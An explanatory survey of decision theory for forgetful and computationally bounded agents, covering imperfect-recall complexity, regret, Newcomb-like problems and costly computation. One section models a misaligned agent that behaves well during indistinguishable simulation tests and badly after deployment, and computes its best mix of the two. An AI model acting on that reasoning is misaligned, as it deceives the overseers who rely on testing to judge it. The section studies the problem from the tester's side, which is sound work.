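In a 2022 working paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out the general case of whether choices made from inside such a game can match the best advance plan. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate the result using two belief rules. Generalised thirding weights each decision point by how often the agent expects to visit it. Generalised double halving considers only the complete courses of events in which the agent faces the present decision at least once, and weights each by its original probability. The best advance plan is always an equilibrium for double halving with EDT, meaning that an agent following it never wants to change its behaviour at any one kind of decision. Every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for thirding with CDT.

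The reverse is false, so an agent can be satisfied with a bad plan. Suppose there are three exits, and the third is worth 6 points and the others nothing. A driver who plans to exit every time gets nothing. With CDT, the driver considers continuing once while keeping the rest of the plan. That leads to the second exit, which is also worth nothing, so the driver sees no reason to change. With EDT, the driver considers changing the choice at every exit together. Tossing a coin at each exit would earn 0.75 points on average, so the driver drops the plan.

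EDT can also leave an agent stuck with a worse plan. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. Going right twice yields 2, going left twice yields 1, and going once each way yields 0. An agent that plans to go left both times gains nothing by changing either choice alone, even if going right twice would yield a million.

### What is hard to compute

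Game theorists long treated imperfect recall as a curiosity, since people forget things but rarely according to clear rules. But designers can specify exactly what software forgets. A medical system might have to delete what it learned about people it rejected as blood donors. Poker programs forget unimportant details to model the current hand more finely. This technique was a key part of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. A team whose members can't communicate acts like one forgetful player, because each member lacks information that another has.

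The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial because passing two identical exits multiplies *p* by itself. Tewolde and colleagues showed that every game of this kind has a polynomial expected payoff, and that any polynomial can be turned into a game with that expected payoff. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing a polynomial whose variables are probabilities.

CDT also has a simple algebraic meaning. If *c* is the probability of continuing and *e* is the probability of exiting, the driver's payoff is 4*ce* + *c*². Its slope is 4*e* + 2*c* in the direction of *c* and 4*c* in the direction of *e*. Substituting *c* = *p* and *e* = 1 − *p* gives 4 − 2*p* and 4*p*, the numerators that the thirder with CDT compared. The equilibria for this pairing are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the polynomial, where the payoff has no upward slope in any allowed direction.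 These include every maximum, but also some points that are not maxima, such as always exiting in the three-exit game.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to several players. The table combines the main results from the two papers with earlier results they build on. "Approximate" allows a tiny error, which can be exponentially small in the size of the game.

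| | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan or Nash equilibrium, exact | ∃ℝ-complete to decide if a target payoff is possible | ∃ℝ-hard, and in ∃∀ℝ, to decide if an equilibrium exists |
| Best plan or Nash equilibrium, approximate | NP-complete to decide if a target payoff is possible | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide if an equilibrium exists |
| EDT equilibrium, approximate | PLS-complete to find, for a fixed number of actions per decision | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide if one exists |
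| CDT equilibrium, approximate | CLS-complete to find | PPAD-complete to find |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and probably no fast algorithm solves them. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems that would probably stay hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly. ∃ℝ covers questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers, and ∃∀ℝ covers the version where the solution must work for all values of some other variables.

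PLS, PPAD and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution. PLS covers searches for a local optimum among discrete options, and PPAD covers searches for a fixed point, such as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. CLS contains the problems that belong to both classes, so they are no harder than the problems in either one, but they probably have no fast algorithm at this precision.

If larger errors are allowed, a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium for one player under causal decision theory (CDT). A fast algorithm can also do this under evidential decision theory (EDT) if the number of actions per decision is fixed. If that number is not fixed, no fast algorithm exists for EDT unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

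The 2023 paper showed that finding CDT equilibria is in CLS only for games with a known lower bound on how often the agent visits any decision it might reach. The 2024 paper removed this condition by measuring every gain from before the game starts. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, take a similar view of players who commit to their strategies in advance.

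The results for several players are worse partly because Nash's guarantee of an equilibrium fails. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. The footballer chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match. If either the footballer or the goalkeeper favours one side, the other player can exploit it, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose each side half the time. But then the footballer's two choices would clash half the time, and the footballer would do better by always picking the same side, so no equilibrium exists. Tossing one coin and using it for both choices would solve the problem, but the footballer would have to remember the result.

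Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that CDT equilibria always exist in games with any number of players. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because its equilibria are easier to find. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because the easy problem is finding any CDT equilibrium, however bad. Deciding whether one yields at least a given payoff is NP-hard even for a single player.

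When an agent cannot face the same-looking decision twice in one run of play, CDT and EDT have the same equilibria here, and the two belief rules also coincide. Much of the wider work on imperfect recall excludes the possibility of such repeats, which is called absentmindedness. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) cites both complexity papers but studies only games without absentmindedness, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules it out by assuming that players always know how many moves have been made.

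### Tests that an agent cannot recognise

Absentmindedness is unavoidable when someone tests an agent in a simulation that looks just like the real world. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such tests in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the first set of benchmark problems for forgetful agents. As an example of a subject that can tell a test from the real world, they mention the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests.

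In a simple case, a misaligned agent gets 10 points for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs another with probability 4/5. An agent that behaves badly in a simulation gets nothing and is never deployed. If the agent behaves well with probability *g*, its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)(10 − 9*g*).

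The first bracket is the chance of reaching deployment, and the second is the payoff there. The agent does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which earns it 2.43 points. With no tests, it would always behave badly. If the tester always ran *n* tests, the agent's best *g* would be 10*n*/(9*n* + 9), up to a maximum of 1, so with nine or more tests its best plan would be to behave well every time.

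In this example, an agent that always behaves badly escapes testing a fifth of the time and earns 2 points on average. Behaving slightly better would reduce its payoff, so always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium. A tester who works out the agent's best plan may therefore be wrong about what the agent will do.

The benchmark set has 61 problems, some with millions of decision points and outcomes. It includes simulation tests, random problems, and a version of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed, modelled on systems that must delete data about unsuitable candidates. Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true maximum, with several gradient-based methods that only look for CDT equilibria.

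Gurobi finished on 28% of the problems. On one simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, the best plan it had found by the four-hour time limit was worth 6.41. Regret matching⁺ found one worth 8.54 in 19 seconds. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the agent's actual behaviour. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The "plus" version resets negative totals to zero.

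Regret matching⁺ converged on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 98%, but only after the researchers tried 27 settings and kept the best. Regret matching⁺ has no settings to tune. It also matched the best payoff found by any method on 71% of the problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent.

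On the simulation problems listed in the main results, though, all the slope-following methods found plans of equal value, and the gains were in speed. On the largest problem, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching⁺ took seven. In every listed case where Gurobi established the true maximum, the faster methods also reached it. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all these methods end up at a plan arbitrarily far below the best, so success on the benchmarks does not guarantee success elsewhere.

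### Which belief is right?

The safety community also took an interest in the absent-minded driver. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, treats it as a Newcomb-like problem in which only imperfect memory links the two decisions. Conversely, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) treat Newcomb's problem as a case of not knowing which copy you are in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

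The argument starts from Neal's point that, in Newcomb's problem, even causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box if you might be the predictor's simulation. If there is a 50% chance that you are, taking one box earns you $499,500 more on average than taking both.

Cooper and colleagues use a coin to model a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates you and follows your choice. This has the same structure as the forgetful car, with one decision on heads and two on tails. A halfer puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, and a thirder puts it at 1/3. With CDT, both take one box, and the thirder expects to gain about $332,667 by doing so. Multiplying this by 1.5, the average number of decisions, gives $499,000, which is the advantage of one-boxing calculated before the game.

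The method also covers cases where nobody runs a simulation. In one example, a woman plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, who decides twice and forgets the first decision. The formula linking the twin's behaviour to hers happens to match a majority vote of three simulated copies of her. If she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being one of these imaginary copies (three for each of the twin's decisions), her best plan becomes stable under CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's. If that behaviour can change abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

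A critic could object that a 6/7 belief in simulations that don't exist is a device for getting the right action out of CDT. The algorithms don't depend on whether the belief is also true or justified. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* examines whether decision problems could settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. The results on equilibria make this look unlikely, since each side has a decision theory that lets it follow the best plan.

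Asking the car's AI to report its belief directly doesn't help either. Suppose the AI states a probability *q* that the driver is good and loses (1 − *q*)² if the driver is good and *q*² if not. If every waking counts, its expected loss is ½(1 − *q*)² + *q*², which is smallest at *q* = 1/3. If only one report per car counts, the expected loss is ½(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 1/2. The designer's choice of scoring scheme therefore already favours one of the two answers.

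## Learning to choose when the environment predicts the choice

The absent-minded driver knows what every exit is worth, but most agents have to learn what their options are worth by trying them. Computer scientists usually use regret to measure how well an agent does this. Oesterheld thinks regret is the wrong measure when the environment predicts the agent, as other players in a game do, and he has helped develop an alternative.

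### Regret

Suppose you choose one of several boxes every day and keep what is inside. You have a fixed set of experts, who may be people or algorithms, and each recommends a box. Your regret after *T* days is

R(*T*) = (earnings from following the best single expert throughout) − (your earnings).

Regret compares the learner's earnings with those of the best expert because nobody can be expected to pick the best box every day, any more than they can be expected to pick the winning lottery numbers. Regret is sublinear if R(*T*)/*T* tends to zero, so in the long run the learner earns at least as much per day as the best expert would have. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a beginner at chess who gets advice from ten people, one of them a grandmaster. A sensible learner should end up playing at least as well as the grandmaster, because the learner can follow the grandmaster's advice.

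This standard suits an agent with limited computing power, since the experts can be whatever strategies the agent is able to compute. It also doesn't require the boxes to follow a stable pattern. An adversary can even fill them, as long as the learner randomises. Suppose an adversary predicts which of two boxes you will take and puts a dollar in the other. If you choose deterministically, you never get anything. One of the boxes held the dollar on at least half of the days, so your regret grows by at least 50 cents a day on average. If you choose at random and the adversary can't foresee your choice, known algorithms bring the average regret towards zero by gradually shifting probability to the experts that have earned more.

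Regret also connects learning to game theory. If all players in a repeated game have low regret, none could have gained much by switching to one fixed action while the others' moves stayed the same. This matches the definition of a Nash equilibrium, except that the players' moves may be correlated. Learners with low regret therefore end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Oesterheld told Filan that he finds regret minimisation compelling and that too few people in agent foundations know about it.

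### Giving up $100 million to avoid regretting $1

His objection starts from a variant of Newcomb's problem. The environment runs your algorithm to find the probability *p* that you will choose the left box. It then puts $1 million in each box for every percentage point of *p*, and adds $1 to the right box. You get $100 million if you always choose left and $1 if you always choose right.

Your expected earnings are 100,000,000*p* + (1 − *p*) dollars. With the boxes filled as they were, an expert who always chose right would have earned 100,000,000*p* + 1 dollars. Your regret is the difference, *p* dollars per round, so you have no regret only if you never choose left. A learner with sublinear regret therefore has to learn to choose right and give up almost all the money. The problem with this comparison is that the expert's earnings include millions that were in the boxes only because you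 were likely to choose left.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a case where regret cannot be used to choose between two options. Both pay ¼ + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the first, so regret is zero whatever the agent does. Yet always choosing the first option earns three times as much as always choosing the second.

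They also dislike having to assume that the agent can randomise unpredictably. They concede that software nearly always can, because an adversary would need to know the exact state of the machine and every input from its cameras and other hardware to predict its choices. But they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on this assumption.

Oesterheld admits that the two boxes are far-fetched, but he thinks they matter because game theory is about environments that predict an agent and respond to it. Some people justify Nash equilibrium by noting that regret minimisers converge to something like it. He thinks this argument assumes much of what it is supposed to show, because regret is already calculated with the other players' moves held fixed.

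A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) could accept the example and still defend regret as a measure of performance, because whatever the boxes contain today, the right box contains a dollar more. The example therefore counts against regret only if causal reasoning is a bad guide when someone is predicting your choice.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique of one of CDT's rivals, accepts that CDT's followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case that is harder to accept, in which CDT's followers hand over money they could have kept.

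Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%.

Whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. It is worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the buyer's beliefs from before the choice. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is ½ or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it, even though the buyer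 will think it is probably empty once he has paid.

The seller can also make the loss certain, which turns the scheme into a Dutch book. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. She has already made her prediction, and the buyer can't bind himself to a plan for Tuesday. Following CDT, on Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have turned down both offers for free. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post on a safety community forum, made a related argument, and a revised version followed in October 2020.

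Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies. One is that perhaps nobody can predict a true follower of CDT. But the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3, and one box then seems to be worth at least $1.05, while the box the buyer takes is worth 94.5 cents on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

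A buyer who chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would make 50 cents on average if the seller has filled one box. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that already looks best. Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you know you are going to make it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable, but an even coin toss between the boxes is. The seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, and then no option is ratifiable.

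Another defence of CDT is that its advice often changes over time, and this isn't always a fault. Before Newcomb's predictor examines you, CDT recommends committing to one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. EDT is similarly inconsistent if both boxes are transparent, and Conitzer's own Dutch book against EDT shows that its followers can lose money too. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in the Newcomb cases something happens between the two moments, such as the prediction or the opening of the boxes, while nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday.

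On Tuesday, the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would keep his 20 cents, but he would still buy a box if there were no Monday offer. This rule also makes irrelevant decisions matter. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines you on Friday and you choose on Saturday. If you had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the rule could require you to take one box, because on Thursday you would have wanted to commit to that. Without the peppermint decision, it would require you to take both.

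In a more successful repair, the buyer uses several probability distributions instead of one and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of these distributions, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it is a strong one. But this repair suggests that the fault may lie in relying on a single probability distribution, and that a causal theorist can fix it without giving up two-boxing.

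### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

The alternative to regret that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer propose avoids asking what other options would have paid. In each round, their agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each of a set of hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

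- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run, so the limit of (1/*T*) Σ (estimate − reward) is zero or less.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by doing what it recommends. Over the tests, the running total of (reward − promise), read off in the rounds where the agent rejects the better promise, must fall without limit.

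The agent can therefore keep rejecting a better promise only if it has tested the hypothesis and found that it falls short.

For example, suppose one option gives a certain reward of *x* and the other gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical fact, so all it can recommend is calculating the digit. A BRIA can't do that, but it can learn which option to choose. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises *x* always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises just under ½ gets more than it promised on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to get the larger of the two amounts on average, which it can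 only do by choosing the digit when *x* is below ½ and the certain option when *x* is above ½.

The criterion also handles a simplified version of the seller's offer, in which one option pays ½ and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A BRIA learns to take the ½. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and prefer whichever option it didn't choose, which is a contradiction. A deterministic agent that sensibly takes the ½ every time has a regret of ½ per round, since the second option "would have" paid 1.

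An agent needs promises because repeating what has worked well can lead to bad choices. Suppose that each round it picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. If it tests the policy of picking the largest number mainly when all the numbers are small, and a worse policy mainly when some are large, the worse policy may have the higher average reward. With promises, the agent judges each policy against its own promise for that round.

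### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by running an auction in every round. The idea was inspired partly by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Every hypothesis has an account of virtual money. It bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, and the agent eventually follows the best of those that deliver the rewards they promise.

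Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, because a good one might do badly in its early tests by chance. The allowance must add up to infinity for each hypothesis, while the average amount given out per round goes to zero. In the paper's example, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which in this example is only about 24 points after a million rounds.

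This caution can make learning extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises and delivers 0.4, and the tenth could deliver 0.5. To outbid the first, the tenth must save more than 0.4 from its allowance, which takes over 10¹⁷ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√*n* · *i*²), the tenth needs only about 430 rounds, but the limit on total overestimation reaches nearly 3,300 points after a million rounds. Oesterheld told Filan that any such schedule has to balance finding good hypotheses quickly against spending time on bad ones.

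Oesterheld and colleagues prove several results about BRIAs:

- If all the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the auction takes only slightly longer, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. A BRIA can't generally be as fast as its hypotheses, though. If it were, a hypothesis could work out what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise the maximum, and the agent would never test it.
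- If an option guarantees some reward and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent earns at least that much on average in the limit. BRIAs therefore learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and nobody can keep extracting money from them.
- If an option's payoffs are random, or too hard for the agent to predict, the agent earns at least their mean on average.

All of this holds only in the limit, and the criterion sets no deadline for learning. Even in the limit, a BRIA must occasionally follow a hypothesis with a terrible record. A forecaster can check predictions without acting on them, but a BRIA has to follow a hypothesis's advice to test it. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, you can't find out whether advice to exercise more is good if you ignore it.

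BRIAs are also myopic. If a blue box gives a high reward now but ruins the rewards of the next 1,000 rounds, a BRIA takes it. Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could bid for future rewards as well. But a hypothesis with a hundred-step plan would then have to account for the possibility that a worse hypothesis wins the auction halfway through.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing a game can converge to play arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the proof uses agents designed to reach the chosen outcome. They test ambitious hypotheses only in rare rounds when the other player is punishing them, so a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 points gets 1. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the BRIA criterion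 but doesn't establish how likely it is.

Two exact copies of an agent learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins both agents' auctions at once, so neither agent ever defects against a cooperator. If the agents differ, a hypothesis can base its recommendation on something the other agent ignores, such as one pixel in an image of a wall, and its agent sometimes defects while the other cooperates. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He told Filan he was unsure whether cooperation can arise unless the two auctions are tuned to be nearly identical, and the same doubt applies to neural networks that are similar but not identical.

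### What ordinary reinforcement learners do

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), asked what standard reinforcement learning algorithms do when the environment responds to the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. The project began at the 2018 AI Safety Camp.

A practical example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully only on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, so careful driving looks good. Once people know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of them, and journey times and safety get worse.

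Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability *p* with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average, and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. The policy earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time. But taking both looks 5 points better to the learner whatever its policy, and it can't settle on the best policy if it keeps exploring.

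They prove in general that if the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the action that looks best, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which here means one whose actions are all optimal given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. Ordinary learners therefore have much the same bias as regret minimisers, though one that stops exploring early might by luck get stuck on taking one box.

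What an agent learns depends on how the prediction works. If the predictor foresees the actual choice with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, an ordinary learner learns to take only one box because doing so has paid better. In earlier experiments, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners likewise chose the action with the highest expected utility in a Newcomb problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because others may know a program's probabilities without knowing how each random choice will turn out.

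A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the agent's policy, but the learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you survive only if Death goes to the other city. Death knows your policy and goes to each city with the same probability as you do. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A common type of learner chooses the action that looks best, except in a small and shrinking share of random tries. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge here. Softmax learners, which choose better-looking actions more often and gradually sharpen this preference, can mix evenly. In experiments on an asymmetric version, they reliably found the right probabilities if the sharpening was slow enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even these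 learners never converge.

Some simple games seem to cause the same trouble. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move with the same probability as you do, and a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If you always played rock, every game would be a draw, which is the best you can do. But a learner that settles on rock learns that paper would beat it, switches to paper, and then learns that scissors would beat paper. In the experiments, the learners kept cycling, and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that the cycling never stops, but they have no proof.

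They still consider value-based learning a sensible place to start, since most real environments respond only partly to the agent's policy and the algorithms are well developed. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) tests an agent in environments that can simulate it, and uses its average performance to measure how well it takes its own behaviour into account.

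A learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies, which would in principle avoid the failure in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues didn't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* follows up on their result with agents that plan for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments, much as the cautious buyer did. So far, the implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

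## Cornell: keep game theory and charge for computation

If calculating a distant digit of π has a cost, an agent betting on that digit can weigh the cost against what the answer would earn and decide not to calculate. The agent may not need a new theory of rational choice to do this. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built a version of game theory around this idea at Cornell. Their agents still maximise expected utility and their solution concept is still Nash equilibrium, but utility includes the cost of computation.

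### A bet on a prime number

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a bet. You see a large random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Ordinary game theory assigns no cost to calculation, so under it you should work out the answer however long the number is. But a right answer earns only $1 more than declining, so if finding it takes more than a dollar's worth of effort or computer time, you should decline unless you are more than 99.9% sure of a guess.

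The bet has a loophole, because primes get rarer as numbers get longer. Above roughly 2,900 binary digits, a random odd number has over a 99.9% chance of being composite, so you could answer "composite" without calculating anything. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, the slides of a 2010 talk, Pass and Halpern use different stakes: $10 for giving up, $1,000 for a right answer, and a penalty of $10,000 per binary digit for a wrong one. A blind guess of "composite" then loses about $28,000 on average, however long the number is.

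The general model is called a machine game. Each player has some private information, known as a type, such as the number in the bet. Each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine reads its player's type and a string of random bits, and its output is the player's action. A complexity function *Cᵢ* gives a number for each run of player *i*'s machine. This number can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program, or the difficulty of finding it. If *t*, *a* and *c* list all the players' types, actions and complexities, player *i*'s expected utility is

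Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) = E[uᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*)],

where the average runs over types and random bits. Nash equilibrium has its usual meaning, with machines as the strategies. Unlike the programs in a program game, these machines do not read each other's code. Other players' complexities can still matter, as in a quiz show where the first contestant to press the buzzer gets to answer.

Economists had charged for computation before. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein had players choose finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and charged the players for each state. Halpern and Pass let the cost depend on the input too, since a program may take far longer on some inputs than on others.

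This approach is appealing largely because it changes so little. Someone who declines the bet is maximising expected utility in the usual sense, so explaining the choice requires no special theory of limited rationality. The approach also explains why players might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which someone could gain a tiny amount ε by switching strategies. If switching costs more than ε, the equilibrium is exact.

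### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In ordinary game theory, rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. If a player's payoff is reduced slightly more for using a program that randomises than for using one that always makes the same move, the game has no equilibrium.

Suppose one player randomises in equilibrium. The payoff from randomising is an average of the payoffs from the individual moves, so at least one of those moves does just as well by itself. Always playing that move saves the extra cost, so the player would switch to it. Therefore neither player can randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one isn't winning, and that player would switch to the move that beats the other's.

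The same thing happens if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and only later steps cost anything. A program that tosses fair coins and must stop by a fixed time can't give three moves exactly equal probabilities, because every probability it produces is a whole number divided by a power of two. But it can get very close by tossing twice and playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, starting again after two tails. If it stops and plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

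Halpern and Pass note that champions of real rock-paper-scissors tournaments don't randomise evenly, because a player who does can't expect to beat anyone. The computation needed to randomise is also a plausible reason, but their model of the game has no equilibrium, so it doesn't predict what the champions do instead.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist under four conditions:

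- The players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, or randomise among them.
- There are finitely many types.
- A computer can calculate the game's probabilities and utilities to any desired precision.
- Randomising is free, so a player who picks a machine at random pays only for running that machine.

The proof treats each machine as a move in an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The equilibrium probabilities might be numbers that no computer can calculate, but they solve a set of polynomial inequalities, and by a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg these inequalities also have a solution in computable numbers. A program can then toss coins until it has picked a machine with the right probabilities. There is no upper limit on how many tosses this takes, so free randomising is a substantial assumption. Halpern and Pass also offer a reading in which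 nobody tosses coins, and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about each player's fixed choice.

Charging for computation also invalidates the revelation principle, which designers of auctions and other mechanisms rely on. The principle is roughly that whatever a designer can achieve in equilibrium, they can also achieve by having everyone report their private information truthfully to a trusted mediator. Suppose two players each hold a 100-digit binary number, and the numbers are either identical or match in at most two places. The players win if they find out which is true while sending at most three digits each. They can do so by comparing the same three places, but they lose if they report their whole numbers to a mediator. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm made a similar point in 2004, without this formal model.

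A designer can also make use of the effort that computation takes. In an example from Pass and Halpern's slides, Alice and Bob want to find out whether they love each other without revealing a love that isn't returned. Each could privately tell a mediator yes or no, and the mediator would announce whether both said yes. But if Alice doesn't love Bob, she already knows that the love isn't mutual, so she can say yes and mislead him. The solution is a protocol in which anyone who says yes has to solve a computational puzzle, without the other person being able to tell. Alice then has no reason to lie if solving the puzzle takes more effort than the trick is worth to her. People who are in love will still solve it if they value their privacy more than the effort.

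### Counting to the last round

When two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, ordinary game theory predicts that they will always defect. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, people often cooperate throughout.

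Halpern and Pass explain this by assuming that remembering the round number lowers a player's payoff. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping count of the rounds. Tit for tat needs no memory if the program receives the opponent's previous move as input each round.

With the payoffs from the first section, defecting in the last round gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. Suppose that a point in round *m* counts for 0.9*ᵐ*, because the players care less about later rounds, and that the memory for a counter costs 0.001. In a game of *N* rounds, counting isn't worthwhile if

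0.9ᴺ × 1 ≤ 0.001,

which first holds at *N* = 66. In Halpern and Pass's own version the last-round gain is 2, and the threshold is 73 rounds.

A program with no memory can't count rounds, so it can't save its defections for the last one. If it defects at random, it might defect in the last round by chance, but an earlier defection gains 1 point and then loses at least 2 in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates. In games of 66 or more rounds, tit for tat is therefore a best reply to itself.

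Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players can also cooperate in equilibrium if their memory has a hard limit. Halpern and Pass object that people are unlikely to use the strategies in such equilibria, which are much more complicated than tit for tat and need large automata.

The threshold hardly depends on the exact cost of memory. If the counter cost a millionth as much, tit for tat would still be stable from 197 rounds. This is mostly because the players care so little about the distant last round. If all rounds counted equally, the last defection would always gain a full point, and a counter costing 0.001 would always be worth having. Halpern and Pass note that the result still holds without discounting if the cost of memory grows without limit as the game gets longer. In a ten-round game with the discount above, the counter would have to cost about 0.35 points for tit for tat to be stable.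 Always defecting needs no memory either and remains an equilibrium, so the model shows that cooperation can be rational but doesn't predict that it will happen.

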